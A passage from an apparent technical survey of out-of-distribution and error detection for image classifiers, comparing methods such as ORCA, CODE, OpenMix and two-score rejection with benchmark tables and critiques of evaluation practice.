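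The table shows results on ImageNet with ViT-B/32, a transformer version of CLIP. AUROC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. "Concept averages" is an earlier classifier that averages an image's similarity to all the concepts of each class.

| Classifier and score | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names, MSP | 58.4% | 0.7944 | 72.9% |
| Concept averages, MSP | 63.2% | 0.8077 | 71.3% |
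| ORCA, counting | 63.0% | 0.8077 | 69.2% |
| ORCA, weighted by rank | 63.2% | 0.8091 | 71.7% |

Compared with using class names, ORCA raises AUROC by about 0.015, but it also changes the classifier. Accuracy rises by almost five points, so the scores are ranking sets of answers that contain different errors, and part of the AUROC gain doesn't come from better detection. The concept-averaging classifier is a fairer comparison because it has the same accuracy. Compared with that classifier's ordinary MSP, ranking the concepts adds 0.0014 to AUROC, and counting them adds nothing.

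Counting reduces FPR95 by about two points compared with concept averages, but the system still accepts 69% of wrong answers when it accepts 95% of right ones. The counting score can take only 25 values on ImageNet, so many images tie, and FPR95 may depend on how the calculation treats ties at the threshold.

On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of ten kinds of land use, rank-weighted ORCA reached an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.739 for concept averages and 0.764 for class names. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse than concept averages (0.890 against 0.893). On RESISC45, a satellite collection with 45 classes, it was marginally worse than averaging several phrasings of each class name with the same version of CLIP (0.782 against 0.784). That is one of the exceptions in Nguyen and colleagues' own results to their claim that ORCA beat every alternative on every measure for satellite images.

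In one ORCA example, a standard classifier confidently labels a picture of a ship "automobile". The picture also includes a road. ORCA is less confident because its top concepts come from two classes, including "four wheels" for automobiles and "trailer" for trucks. The classifier's answer here is wrong, rather than right on bad grounds, and ORCA's concept matches are wrong too, since a ship doesn't have four wheels. If the road had favoured only automobile concepts, ORCA would also have been confident.

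ORCA therefore measures agreement among descriptions. If a camel classifier relied on sand but the image also matched "humps on back", the answer would still get a high score. Separate tests check whether an explanation reflects what a model used.

### Missing parts

An image labelled "bird" should raise suspicion if it shows no wings, beak or tail. *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector called CODE, which is based on this idea. CODE needs no part labels and leaves the classifier unchanged.

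CODE uses the classifier's last convolutional layer, which holds a feature vector for each region of the image. For each class it learns four or six small pattern detectors. Training rewards each detector for responding strongly to a single place in every image of the class, and penalises detectors that crowd onto the same place. To score a new image, CODE takes each detector's strongest response Hᵢ and compares it with the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of its responses to training images:

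part score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

CODE averages the part scores within each class, then averages the class scores, weighting each by the class's softmax probability. A part with a typical response scores 0.5, and one whose response is two standard deviations weaker scores 0.12. If two of a bird's four parts are typical and the other two are that weak, the score for the bird class is 0.31. CODE can also mark the parts it found and show a typical training example of each.

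The first three columns below give AUROCs for separating ID from OOD images, each averaged over four collections of tests. For the unknown-classes column, the researchers split the classes of one data set into known and unknown. For the last column, they altered ID images by increasing amounts, either adding noise or blurring, darkening or rotating them. This column gives the rank correlation between the strength of the change and the fall in average confidence, where 1 is perfect.

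| Score | Unknown classes | Near OOD | Far OOD | Link to strength of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.879 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.855 | 0.869 | 0.924 | 0.63 |
| ViM | 0.811 | 0.844 | 0.931 | 0.69 |
| CODE, four parts | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.868 | 0.75 |

CODE did worse than the plain MSP on all three detection averages. It did best on the altered images, where the MSP sometimes moved in the wrong direction. On ImageNet, for example, average MSP tended to rise as the researchers added noise. But like PaRCE's test on altered images, this test compares groups rather than individual answers, and it doesn't measure whether the classifier was still right.

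Training does not confine the patterns to the object. If most photographs of a bird species include a branch, a detector could learn the branch as a "part" of the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest looking at the patterns as a sanity check, which would at least let a developer notice this. They also hope that showing the parts will make users more willing to accept the detector. That goal is risky on its own, because acceptance helps only if users accept the right decisions.

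### Changing the features that matter

CODE checks whether expected evidence is present. An attribution method instead estimates how much each feature of the input contributed to the classifier's answer, which is closer to checking the reasons behind the answer. In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, Jha, Raj and colleagues compute a confidence score by changing features of the input and examining the effect on the output. An image has too many features to try every change, so they use attributions to choose which ones to alter. The method needs only the trained model, without its training data, an ensemble or a separate set of images for calibration.

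Jha and colleagues tested the score on OOD images and on adversarial examples, which an attacker has altered to cause errors. Both the score and the classifier's accuracy were low on these images. This again compares groups rather than individual answers. An answer can also be stable even if the reasons behind it are bad. For example, an answer that depends on a forest filling much of a photograph could stay the same through many small changes.

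### Breaking a rule

Developers sometimes know in advance what evidence an answer needs. A stop sign in Germany must be red and octagonal, so a blue "stop sign" is suspect however confident the classifier is. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, turned such knowledge into a detector for 43 types of German traffic sign. Three separate networks predict an image's label, colour and shape, and a logic program checks the results against rules such as

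label = stop sign → colour = red and shape = octagon

The three networks can produce 1,720 combinations, but only 43 satisfy the rules. The system rejects an image if its combination is not one of the 43. Otherwise, it scores the image by combining the confidence of the three networks.

For traffic signs, when the OOD images were textures, scenes and everyday objects, the detector did significantly better than the established scores over ten training runs. It also did better than averaging the same three networks' confidence without the rules, so the rules improved detection.

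The method did less well on primates, where the rules came from a hierarchy of categories in which a gibbon must be a lesser ape, a lesser ape must be an ape, and an ape can't be a monkey. The detector was better than chance, but other methods often outperformed it. It also rejected some ordinary primate images because the networks contradicted one another. The classifier had mislabelled 46.8% of these rejected images, compared with 18.6% of all the ID images. Nearly half of these apparent false alarms therefore flagged real errors, but the rest discarded correct answers.

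Kirchheim and colleagues prove that adding networks for more concepts can't make it more likely that every network is correct, and in practice it usually makes this less likely. If each network is correct 95% of the time and their errors are independent, three networks are all correct on 86% of images, and ten are all correct on only 60%. Adding a rule can only increase the number of rejected images, so a large set of rules may be safe but reject too many images to be useful.

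The rules also check only the label network's answer, not how the network reached it. The network could recognise stop signs by the road junctions behind them, and the colour and shape networks would still confirm the label. The system would catch this mistake only when a junction led the network to choose a label that the sign's colour or shape contradicts.

### A heatmap that doubles as a score

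When a detector rejects an image, a developer may want to know which part of the image caused the rejection. Hornauer and Belagiannis, in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a network that answers this question and detects OOD images at the same time. A decoder receives the classifier's features and predicted class, and produces a map the size of the image. For ID images, the target during training is a blank map. For OOD training images, the researchers build a target in three steps:

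1. Take the class that the classifier predicts, even though it may be wrong.
2. Among the ID training images of that class, find the one with the closest features.
3. Subtract the OOD image from it, pixel by pixel, after scaling both to the same range.

To score a new image, the system takes the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel of the map and averages these values. A high average means the image is probably OOD. The table gives AUROCs for separating ID from OOD images with ResNet classifiers. The ReAct method caps unusually large feature values before scoring.

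| Training data | MSP | Mahalanobis | Energy | ReAct | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.821 | 0.842 | 0.867 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.855 | 0.853 |

The heatmap method had an advantage because its decoder learned from OOD images, 10,000 for the CIFAR classifiers and 20,000 for TinyImageNet. These came from different collections than the test images, but the other scores used the fixed classifier without any such training. Liu and colleagues' energy score also improved greatly once they trained with OOD images, so the extra data could account for much of the heatmap method's gain. A fairer comparison would be to train an ordinary ID-or-OOD classifier on the same features and images, then test whether producing a map improves on it.

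The map is also harder to interpret than it looks. A bright region marks where the decoder estimates that the input differs from one similar training image, and it makes that estimate from features, without receiving the input image itself. In the landscape and texture examples, the bright regions spread over the whole image, so a developer learns little about the cause.

Hornauer and Belagiannis also brightened a photograph of a horse and lowered its contrast. More of the map lit up as the changes grew stronger, although the horse's head stayed dark at the highest brightness. They treat heavily altered images as ones the detector should flag. Someone concerned with errors would first ask whether the classifier still recognised the horse.

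### Concepts that reproduce a detector's decisions

*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for explaining a detector's decisions afterwards, without changing the detector. Here a concept is a direction in one of the classifier's inner layers. An image scores high for a concept if the features of some region point strongly in that direction. The method learns the directions without human labels, and people then name them by looking at the image regions with the highest scores.

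The explanation should contain enough information to reproduce what the detector does. To test this, Choi and colleagues use a small network to rebuild the layer's features from the concept scores alone. They pass the rebuilt features through the rest of the classifier and run the detector again. Detection completeness compares the results:

completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (AUROC with original features − 0.5)

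If the original detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and the rebuilt one 0.86, completeness is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90. The researchers also train the concepts to give clearly different scores to images the detector accepts and images it rejects, so that a person can see the contrast.

They explained five detectors for a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, using photographs of places as OOD images. An earlier method had learned concepts to explain the classifier. Those concepts preserved nearly all of the classifier's accuracy but reproduced the detectors poorly, with completeness between 0.67 and 0.77. The new concepts raised completeness to between 0.94 and 0.97. An explanation of why a classifier chose "collie" can therefore omit much of what a detector uses to decide whether to trust that choice.

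Choi and colleagues rank the concepts for each class by Shapley value, which averages how much completeness rises when a concept is added to each possible set of the others. For images that the classifier labels "dolphin", two of the most important concepts for the energy detector look like dolphin skin and a wavy sea surface. The researchers consider this consistent with human intuition. On the view that reasons should be checked, it is also a warning, because a detector that relies on waves might reject a dolphin in an aquarium or accept another animal swimming in the sea.

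In another case, the energy detector rejected a photograph of a horse that the classifier had called a collie. Horses are a known class, so Choi and colleagues count the rejection as a detector error. The concept scores indicate that the detector rejected the image because it didn't look like a typical collie. For a user who wants to avoid wrong answers, rejecting it was right. Choi and colleagues found that such classifier mistakes were the most common cause of detector "errors", which supports Narasimhan and colleagues' objection to the usual OOD tests.

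The explanation also showed how the horse differed from the typical horse in the training data, whose main concepts were a round brown body and a brown oval face. A developer could try to fix this by adding horses of other colours, but Choi and colleagues don't test whether such changes improve a detector.

### Mapping low competence to regions

When an image gets a low competency score, the five methods in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* try to find the regions responsible:

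- **Cropping** divides the image into a grid and scores each cell as a separate image.
- **Masking** keeps one segment of the image, hides everything else and scores what remains.
- **Perturbation** alters one segment at a time and blames that segment if the score rises.
- **Gradients** measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, and averages this over each segment.
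- **Reconstruction** hides one segment and has an autoencoder fill it in. A poor match suggests that the segment is unfamiliar.

In the kinds of moon, sign and park images used to test PaRCE, the researchers marked by hand every pixel that showed something absent from the training data, such as an astronaut or the digit 2 on a 20 km/h sign. "Found" is the share of these pixels that a method marked as unfamiliar, and "accuracy" is the share of all pixels that it labelled correctly.

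| Method | Moon: accuracy | Moon: found | Signs: accuracy | Signs: found | Park: accuracy | Park: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 71% | 70% | 22% | 54% | 38% | 48% |
| Masking | 84% | 33% | 48% | 20% | 35% | 29% |
| Perturbation | 84% | 30% | 84% | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Gradients | 82% | 51% | 84% | 61% | 77% | 81% |
| Reconstruction | 96% | 89% | 92% | 58% | 76% | 79% |

The accuracy figures for signs are misleading. The reported rates imply that the digit 2 covers 3% to 4% of the pixels, so a map that marked no pixels would be about 96% accurate, more than any of the five methods. Only 26% of the pixels that reconstruction marked on the signs belonged to the digit. A 2 looks much like a 3, which the classifier had been trained on, and parts of the background may have been less like its training data than the digit was.

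Reconstruction and gradients were the most useful methods overall, and both usually ran in about a tenth of a second. Ordinary maps of the regions that contributed to a classifier's prediction were far worse at marking unfamiliar objects. The best of ten such methods found 39% of the unfamiliar pixels in the moon images, compared with 89% for reconstruction. A region can be unfamiliar without contributing to the predicted class, so this isn't a fault in those maps.

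But reconstruction is limited as an explanation because it doesn't use the competency score. It can mark an astronaut in the corner even if the astronaut had no effect on the score. The Gradients method directly measures how much the score depends on each pixel, at least for small changes. A method can therefore be better at locating unfamiliar objects but worse at explaining why the detector flagged an image. Comparing its results with hand-marked objects tests only how well it locates them.

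### Counterfactual images

A map of regions is little help when the whole image is too bright or noisy. Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, instead produce a similar image with a high competence score. Comparing the two should reveal the problem. For example, if the new image is darker, the original was probably too bright.

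They take the competence score from PaRCE. Their simplest method changes the pixels of an image X step by step to reduce

−competence(X′) + γ · distance(X, X′)

The constant γ sets how much the new image X′ may differ from the original. A second method instead measures the distance between the classifier's features for the two images. The other three use PaRCE's autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. One returns the rebuilt image, another adjusts the code to raise competence before rebuilding, and the third rebuilds the most similar image from a held-out ID set.

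Pohland and Tomlin tested 600 low-competence images of the moon and 600 of speed-limit signs. In each set, 100 images contained an unfamiliar object or digit, and the rest had the wrong brightness, contrast or saturation, or were noisy or pixelated. The table gives the share of new images that reached high competence.

| Method | Moon | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Change pixels, stay visually close | 80% | 98% |
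| Change pixels, keep features close | 81% | 96% |
| Rebuild the image | 89% | 75% |
| Adjust the code, then rebuild | 98% | 100% |
| Rebuild the most similar ID image | 99.5% | 91% |

An image can get a high competence score without being a good explanation. Changing pixels directly often made differences too small to see, or added unrealistic marks without correcting the real problem. The autoencoder methods usually corrected it, removing the astronauts or the noise and replacing the digit 2 with a digit the classifier had been trained on. However, their success rates may be inflated, because the same autoencoder supplies part of the competence score and the images it produces are likely to score as familiar whatever they show.

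To test whether the new images convey the cause, Pohland and Tomlin gave them to Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images. They described the classifier's training data, asked why competence was low and judged each reply by hand. With only the original image, the model's replies were correct for 19% of the images in each set. With a counterfactual from one of the autoencoder methods, they were correct for 35% to 37% of the moon images and 29% to 31% of the sign images.

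Accuracy varied widely by cause. Without a counterfactual, the model identified the cause correctly for more than 90% of pixelated images and at most 10% of any other kind, which suggests that it answered "pixelation" for almost every image. Counterfactuals helped most with noise, where accuracy on the moon images rose from 6% to between 73% and 82%. The model almost never detected the unknown digit on the signs, with or without a counterfactual.

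Fine-tuning the language model on a few thousand images with correct explanations helped much more. The fine-tuned model identified the cause from the original image alone 98% of the time for the moon and almost 100% for the signs. Adding a counterfactual did not clearly help, and it slightly lowered accuracy on the moon images. A developer who can collect such examples may not need counterfactuals, but these results cover only six causes, which the researchers chose in advance.

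## Does unfamiliarity predict error?

Papers on OOD detection usually measure how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, although the stated goal of many is to catch a classifier's mistakes. Guérin and colleagues therefore treat OOD detection as a proxy for error detection and test how good a proxy it is.

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

The 54 tests used three training sets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers (SVHN), with two networks for each, a DenseNet and a ResNet. Each training set was paired with nine OOD collections. Three contained unknown classes, three contained covariate shift (brightened, blurred or pixelated test images), and three contained adversarial attacks.

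Guérin and colleagues first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. They measured its recall, the share of the classifier's errors that it rejects, and its precision, the share of its rejections that are errors. For unknown classes, precision is always 1 because the classifier can't label those images correctly. The median recall over the 18 tests with unknown classes was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector accepted more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower still for covariate shift and attacks, and precision also fell because the classifiers got many of those images right.

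Both figures depend only on the classifier's error rates and the mix of images. If a share π of the images is OOD, and the error rates are e_in on ID images and e_out on OOD images, then

recall = π·e_out / (π·e_out + (1 − π)·e_in), and precision = e_out

The brightness series from the same paper is a practical example of this. The figures in the table are for an equal mix of original and altered images and a hypothetical perfect detector that rejects all the altered ones.

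| Images to reject | Accuracy on them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 0.804 | 20% | 76% |
| Brightness factor 3 | 0.552 | 45% | 88% |
| Brightness factor 4 | 0.379 | 62% | 91% |
| Unknown classes | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The classifier's accuracy on the original images is 93.7%. There is no natural cut-off, so Guérin and colleagues used factor 3 as a covariate shift in their tests, but the classifier still gets 55% of the images right at that level.

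One unambiguous definition would count a set of images as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of 80%, factor 2 would be in-distribution (ID) and factor 3 would be OOD. But this definition depends on the classifier and applies to whole sets, so it can't be used to decide whether to accept a single image.

Recall also depends on how common OOD images are. With this classifier, a perfect detector of unknown classes catches 94% of errors if half the images belong to unknown classes, 64% if a tenth do, and 14% if one in a hundred does. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* notes that most inputs to a deployed system come from known classes. Tests with many OOD images may therefore greatly overstate the share of a system's errors that OOD detection can catch.

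### Choosing between real detectors

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, or monitors. Four used the MSP or energy, each with and without ReAct's cap on feature values, and the fifth used Mahalanobis distance. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. For each pair of monitors, they checked statistically whether one was consistently better across the 54 tests.

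Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for detecting the classifier's errors, but not for detecting OOD images. The benefits of ReAct were also easier to see for errors. A developer who picks a monitor by its OOD results may therefore pick the wrong one for catching mistakes. These tests indicate which monitor tends to be better, but not how many more errors it would catch. Guérin and colleagues also set thresholds at the value that best balanced precision and recall, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

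Changing the target also changes which training images a monitor should treat as normal. The ResNet misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and many of these were outliers that stretched the boxes. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but statistically clear. It also suggests that unfamiliarity and error are related, since the images the network misclassified often had unusual features.

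### One benchmark for every source of failure

Jaeger and colleagues built a broader benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare scores from research fields that had rarely tested against one another. It covers six data sets, including wildlife photographs and medical images, and the following sources of failure:

- ordinary test images that the classifier gets wrong
- corrupted images, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths
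- sub-class shifts, such as a new breed of a known animal or images from a different hospital
- unknown classes, both near and far

The main measure is AURC. In tests with unknown classes, the researchers leave out ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so ordinary errors don't affect the result.

The table gives AURC (lower is better), multiplied by 1,000, for vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100.

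| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| New sub-classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Unknown classes: CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| Unknown classes: house numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

AURC cannot be compared across rows because it rises with the share of images the classifier must get wrong. If half of the images belong to unknown classes and the rest are classified correctly, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 153.

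Unfamiliarity predicts error on ordinary images. The transformer gets 8.4% of the CIFAR-100 test images wrong, so accepting images in random order would give an AURC of about 84. Mahalanobis distance does far better, at 21.4, but the MSP scores 14.2 and needs no record of the training features. The MSP's advantage is much larger for new sub-classes.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across the whole range of failures. They use two such baselines, the plain MSP and an average from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with random units switched off. One or the other was best or close to best on every ordinary test set and every shift except unknown classes. The dropout average sometimes beat the plain MSP. For a convolutional network on ordinary wildlife photographs, it scored 52.6 and the plain MSP 62.3, where lower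 is better.

On far OOD, the leading scores were the maximum logit, its dropout average and Mahalanobis distance. Jaeger and colleagues write that these scores lose their lead on near OOD, except for Mahalanobis distance on house numbers. Their figures show another exception, since Mahalanobis distance also beat the MSP when classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 were tested with CIFAR-10 as the unknown classes. On wildlife classes left out of training, however, it did much worse than the MSP (360 against 267).

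Distance-based scores also don't always perform best on far OOD data. For the CIFAR-100 transformer, Mahalanobis distance did better than the MSP on TinyImageNet (222 against 255) but worse on house numbers. Jaeger and colleagues class TinyImageNet as far OOD for CIFAR-100, whereas OpenOOD classes it as near, so whether OOD methods lead on far OOD depends partly on which datasets are labeled far.

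The benchmark also tests methods designed to detect errors. One of them, ConfidNet, had a higher AUROC than the dropout average for detecting the errors of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But averaging over dropout runs also made the classifier more accurate. The dropout average was better on AURC, which reflects both error detection and accuracy. It scored 5.23 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.32 and 72.7 for ConfidNet (lower is better).

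In other comparisons, numerical rounding may have made the MSP look worse than it is. A very confident network can have a top probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, so different scores become tied. For the CIFAR-10 transformer, the MSP's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, a larger difference than many of those reported between methods.

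### Why better OOD detection can hide errors

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* explains the conflict by comparing Chow's rule, which is ideal for catching errors, with a threshold on the density ratio, which is ideal for catching OOD images.

A classifier with a single feature shows how much these rules can differ. Suppose the feature is normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of −2 for apes and 2 for bears. Apes and bears are equally common, and OOD images are spread evenly across the feature's values, so the density ratio depends only on ID density.

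| Feature value | Probability of the likelier class | ID density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.200 |
| 4 | almost 1 | 0.027 |
| 8 | almost 1 | 0.000000003 |

Chow's rule rejects the image at 0 first, because that image is equally likely to belong to either class. The density rule rejects the image at 8 first, then the one at 4, then the one at 0. It therefore can't reject the ambiguous image at 0 without also rejecting the one at 4, which is almost certainly a bear if it belongs to a known class. The MSP has the opposite weakness and never rejects the image at 8. OOD images that fall between the two classes get a low MSP, which helps explain why the MSP is also a reasonable baseline for OOD detection.

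Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured this conflict in *OpenMix* by testing the same methods on both tasks. The table shows their results for a WideResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD figures are averages over six collections of textures, house numbers and scenes. LogitNorm trains the network on logit vectors rescaled to a fixed length. Outlier Exposure trains it to give every class equal probability on extra OOD images, here drawn from a set of 300,000.

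| Method | Errors: AUROC | Errors: FPR95 | OOD: AUROC | OOD: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.931 | 30.2% | 0.923 | 40.8% |
| Maximum logit | 0.906 | 37.0% | 0.931 | 26.7% |
| Energy | 0.905 | 39.1% | 0.936 | 25.5% |
| ODIN | 0.747 | 62.0% | 0.934 | 26.9% |
| LogitNorm | 0.911 | 46.1% | 0.975 | 13.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.931 | 38.8% | 0.986 | 3.5% |
| OpenMix | 0.948 | 22.1% | 0.969 | 16.9% |

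Every method between the MSP and OpenMix in the table detects OOD images better than the MSP, but none detects errors better. A developer who switched from the MSP to ODIN would accept far fewer OOD images at this threshold but twice as many errors on known classes. Error detection doesn't always worsen this much. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure leaves the AUROC for errors almost unchanged and worsens error detection mainly near the 95% threshold. On CIFAR-100, it lowers the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.864.

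Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage from Outlier Exposure to how the network learns to separate known from unknown. Training it to be unsure about outliers also lowers its confidence in many correct answers. The features of each class become more tightly packed relative to the distances between classes. This leaves more empty space for OOD images, but a bear misclassified as an ape already lies close to the apes, and packing the apes more tightly makes the bear harder to distinguish from them.

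#### Training for both tasks

OpenMix, which Zhu and colleagues propose, uses the same outlier images differently. It adds a "reject" class during training and blends each outlier with a training image:

mixed image = λ · training image + (1 − λ) · outlier

The target probabilities follow the same proportions, so an image that is 70% bear and 30% outlier has targets of 0.7 for "bear" and 0.3 for "reject". The mixed images lie closer to the known classes than ordinary outliers do, so they better represent the images on which the network makes mistakes. After training, the system ignores the reject class and uses the MSP over the original classes.

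The reject class and blending worked best together. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.901 with neither, 0.912 with only the reject class, 0.871 with only blending, and 0.921 with both.

OpenMix reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. In the table it beats the MSP on both tasks, but it accepts almost five times as many OOD images as Outlier Exposure. On the ResNet its FPR95 for OOD images was 39.7%, worse than energy's 34.0%. OpenMix also raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2%, so the methods are ranking different sets of errors.

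*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* recommends another approach, which needs no outliers. It trains the network towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Changing a correct answer then takes a larger change to the weights, which should widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on the WideResNet, this raised the AUROC to 0.957 for detecting errors and 0.962 for detecting OOD images. Better training can therefore improve both tasks, and the conflict between them is strongest when a developer changes only the score.

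### Two scores with two thresholds

A developer could also stop asking one number to do both jobs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use one score for familiarity and another for confidence, each with its own threshold. The system answers only if

s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID

This is simpler than the combined rejection rule, but an image that barely passes both thresholds gets an answer even if the combined chance of error is too high.

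Li and colleagues propose two measures for such systems. The first, DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring"), balances precision and recall. These terms now refer to the accepted answers:

precision = correct answers accepted / all answers accepted

recall = correct answers accepted / all ID images

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds. Suppose there are 100 ID images, and the system accepts 70 that it classifies correctly, 5 that it misclassifies, and 5 images of unknown classes. Precision is 70/80 = 0.875, recall is 70/100 = 0.70, and F1 is 0.78. The denominator of recall includes the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so a more accurate classifier can reach a higher F1.

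The second measure, DS-AURC, adapts the risk-coverage curve. Coverage here is the share of ID images the system accepts, and risk is the share of all accepted images that it gets wrong, with every accepted image from an unknown class counted as an error. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level.

Neither measure can get worse when a developer adds a second score, because the second score can be ignored. Even a random second score might appear to help slightly. The thresholds for both measures are also chosen using the test labels. A small gain is therefore weak evidence that the second score is useful.

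#### The CutMix example

Li and colleagues argue for joint measures by comparing two ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-100, one with ordinary training and one trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix slightly raised accuracy, from 77.3% to 77.8%, and made handwritten digits easier to detect as OOD. But it made the MSP worse at ranking errors below correct predictions on ordinary images, so which classifier is better depends on the measure.

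Ordinary training does better on the joint measures in this example, where the familiarity score compares an image's class probabilities with those typical of each class. But with nearest-neighbour distance and a wider set of far-OOD images, CutMix does better, with a DS-AURC (multiplied by 1,000, as below) of 312 against 335 for ordinary training. On near-OOD images, ordinary training is still better, at 197 against 217. A joint measure combines both kinds of failure in one number, but the developer still has to decide which images and familiarity score to test.

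#### Near and far OOD

Li and colleagues paired the MSP with various OOD scores. The table compares the DS-AURC of the MSP alone with that of the best pair in each test.

| Network and training data | Near: MSP | Near: best pair | Far: MSP | Far: best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 202 | 196 | 368 | 313 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 241 | 226 | 98 | 77 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L, ImageNet | 168 | 146 | 48 | 39 |

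They conclude that OOD scores help considerably with far OOD but only marginally with near OOD. The first two networks support this, with reductions of 3% and 6% on near OOD and 15% and 21% on far OOD. The third, a large transformer, fits less well, since adding ReAct reduces its DS-AURC by 13% on near OOD and 18% on far OOD. A stronger network may have features that distinguish similar classes better, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

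Better training helped as much as adding a second score, or more. Li and colleagues' recipe, SURE+, combines stronger alterations of the training images with a search for flat minima and an average of the network's weights over time. With SURE+ and the MSP alone, the CIFAR-100 ResNet scored 173 on near OOD and 314 on far OOD. The near-OOD result beats every pair of scores on the ordinary network, and the far-OOD result almost equals the best pair.

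The thresholds are a harder problem. In one experiment, Li and colleagues chose them using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then replaced CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits for the test. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Scores | Thresholds from CIFAR-10 | Best thresholds for digits |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still beats ReAct when the thresholds were chosen on the wrong OOD data, but only by about one point. The pair has two thresholds that can be set badly, and the wrong ones lower its result by almost six points. The best MSP threshold for digits was 0.371, compared with the 0.927 chosen on CIFAR-10.

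### When novelty is the right target

Defenders of OOD detection as a separate goal can reply that a classifier is always wrong on an input from an unknown class, so rejecting that input sacrifices no correct answer. Accepting it may also be much worse than an ordinary mistake. For a food classifier, identifying a poisonous plant as spinach is worse than confusing two soups. On this view, the imperfect recall in Guérin and colleagues' tests means only that the system needs a second safeguard for errors on known classes.

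Another reply is that some users want a warning even when the answer is right. A hospital may have measured a classifier's accuracy on images from one scanner but not on images from a new one. It could reasonably send every image from the new scanner to a doctor until it has checked enough of them. Some of the rejected answers would be correct, but the hospital does not yet know how many. A developer may also want to collect unfamiliar images for retraining, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

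Jaeger and colleagues accept part of this defence. In anomaly detection there may be no classifier and no class labels, so the outlier label is the natural target. They object that in most OOD papers, researchers do have a classifier and say they aim to catch its failures, but never test whether their methods do so. The defence therefore works for a developer who wants to find novelty for its own sake, but it doesn't justify using OOD results as evidence that a system catches errors.

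How well novelty predicts error depends on the type of shift. If an input belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on, every answer is wrong, so detecting novelty also detects error. Current OOD scores often do this better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) when the unknown class is very different from the training classes, but they are much less reliable when it is similar. Under covariate shift, where the classes are the same but the inputs look different, the value of a novelty warning depends on how far accuracy has fallen and on the consequences of rejecting an input.

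If a mistake is five times as bad as a human check, Chow's rule is to accept an answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. A system that must accept or reject all answers at a given brightness level should then accept those at factor 2, where accuracy is 80.4%, and reject those at factors 3 and 4. Even at factor 4, 38% of the rejected answers are right. A score that ranks answers within a brightness level could recover some of these, and Jaeger and colleagues' results on corrupted images suggest that softmax baselines would do this better than measures of unfamiliarity.

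## Can a classifier recognise what it was never taught?

Training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both. If its features don't capture that difference, no score computed from them can detect it. Even if they do, a detector still has to find the difference without having seen any aeroplanes. Researchers disagree about how serious each problem is and whether solving it requires exposing the network to other classes.

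### Confidence far from the training data

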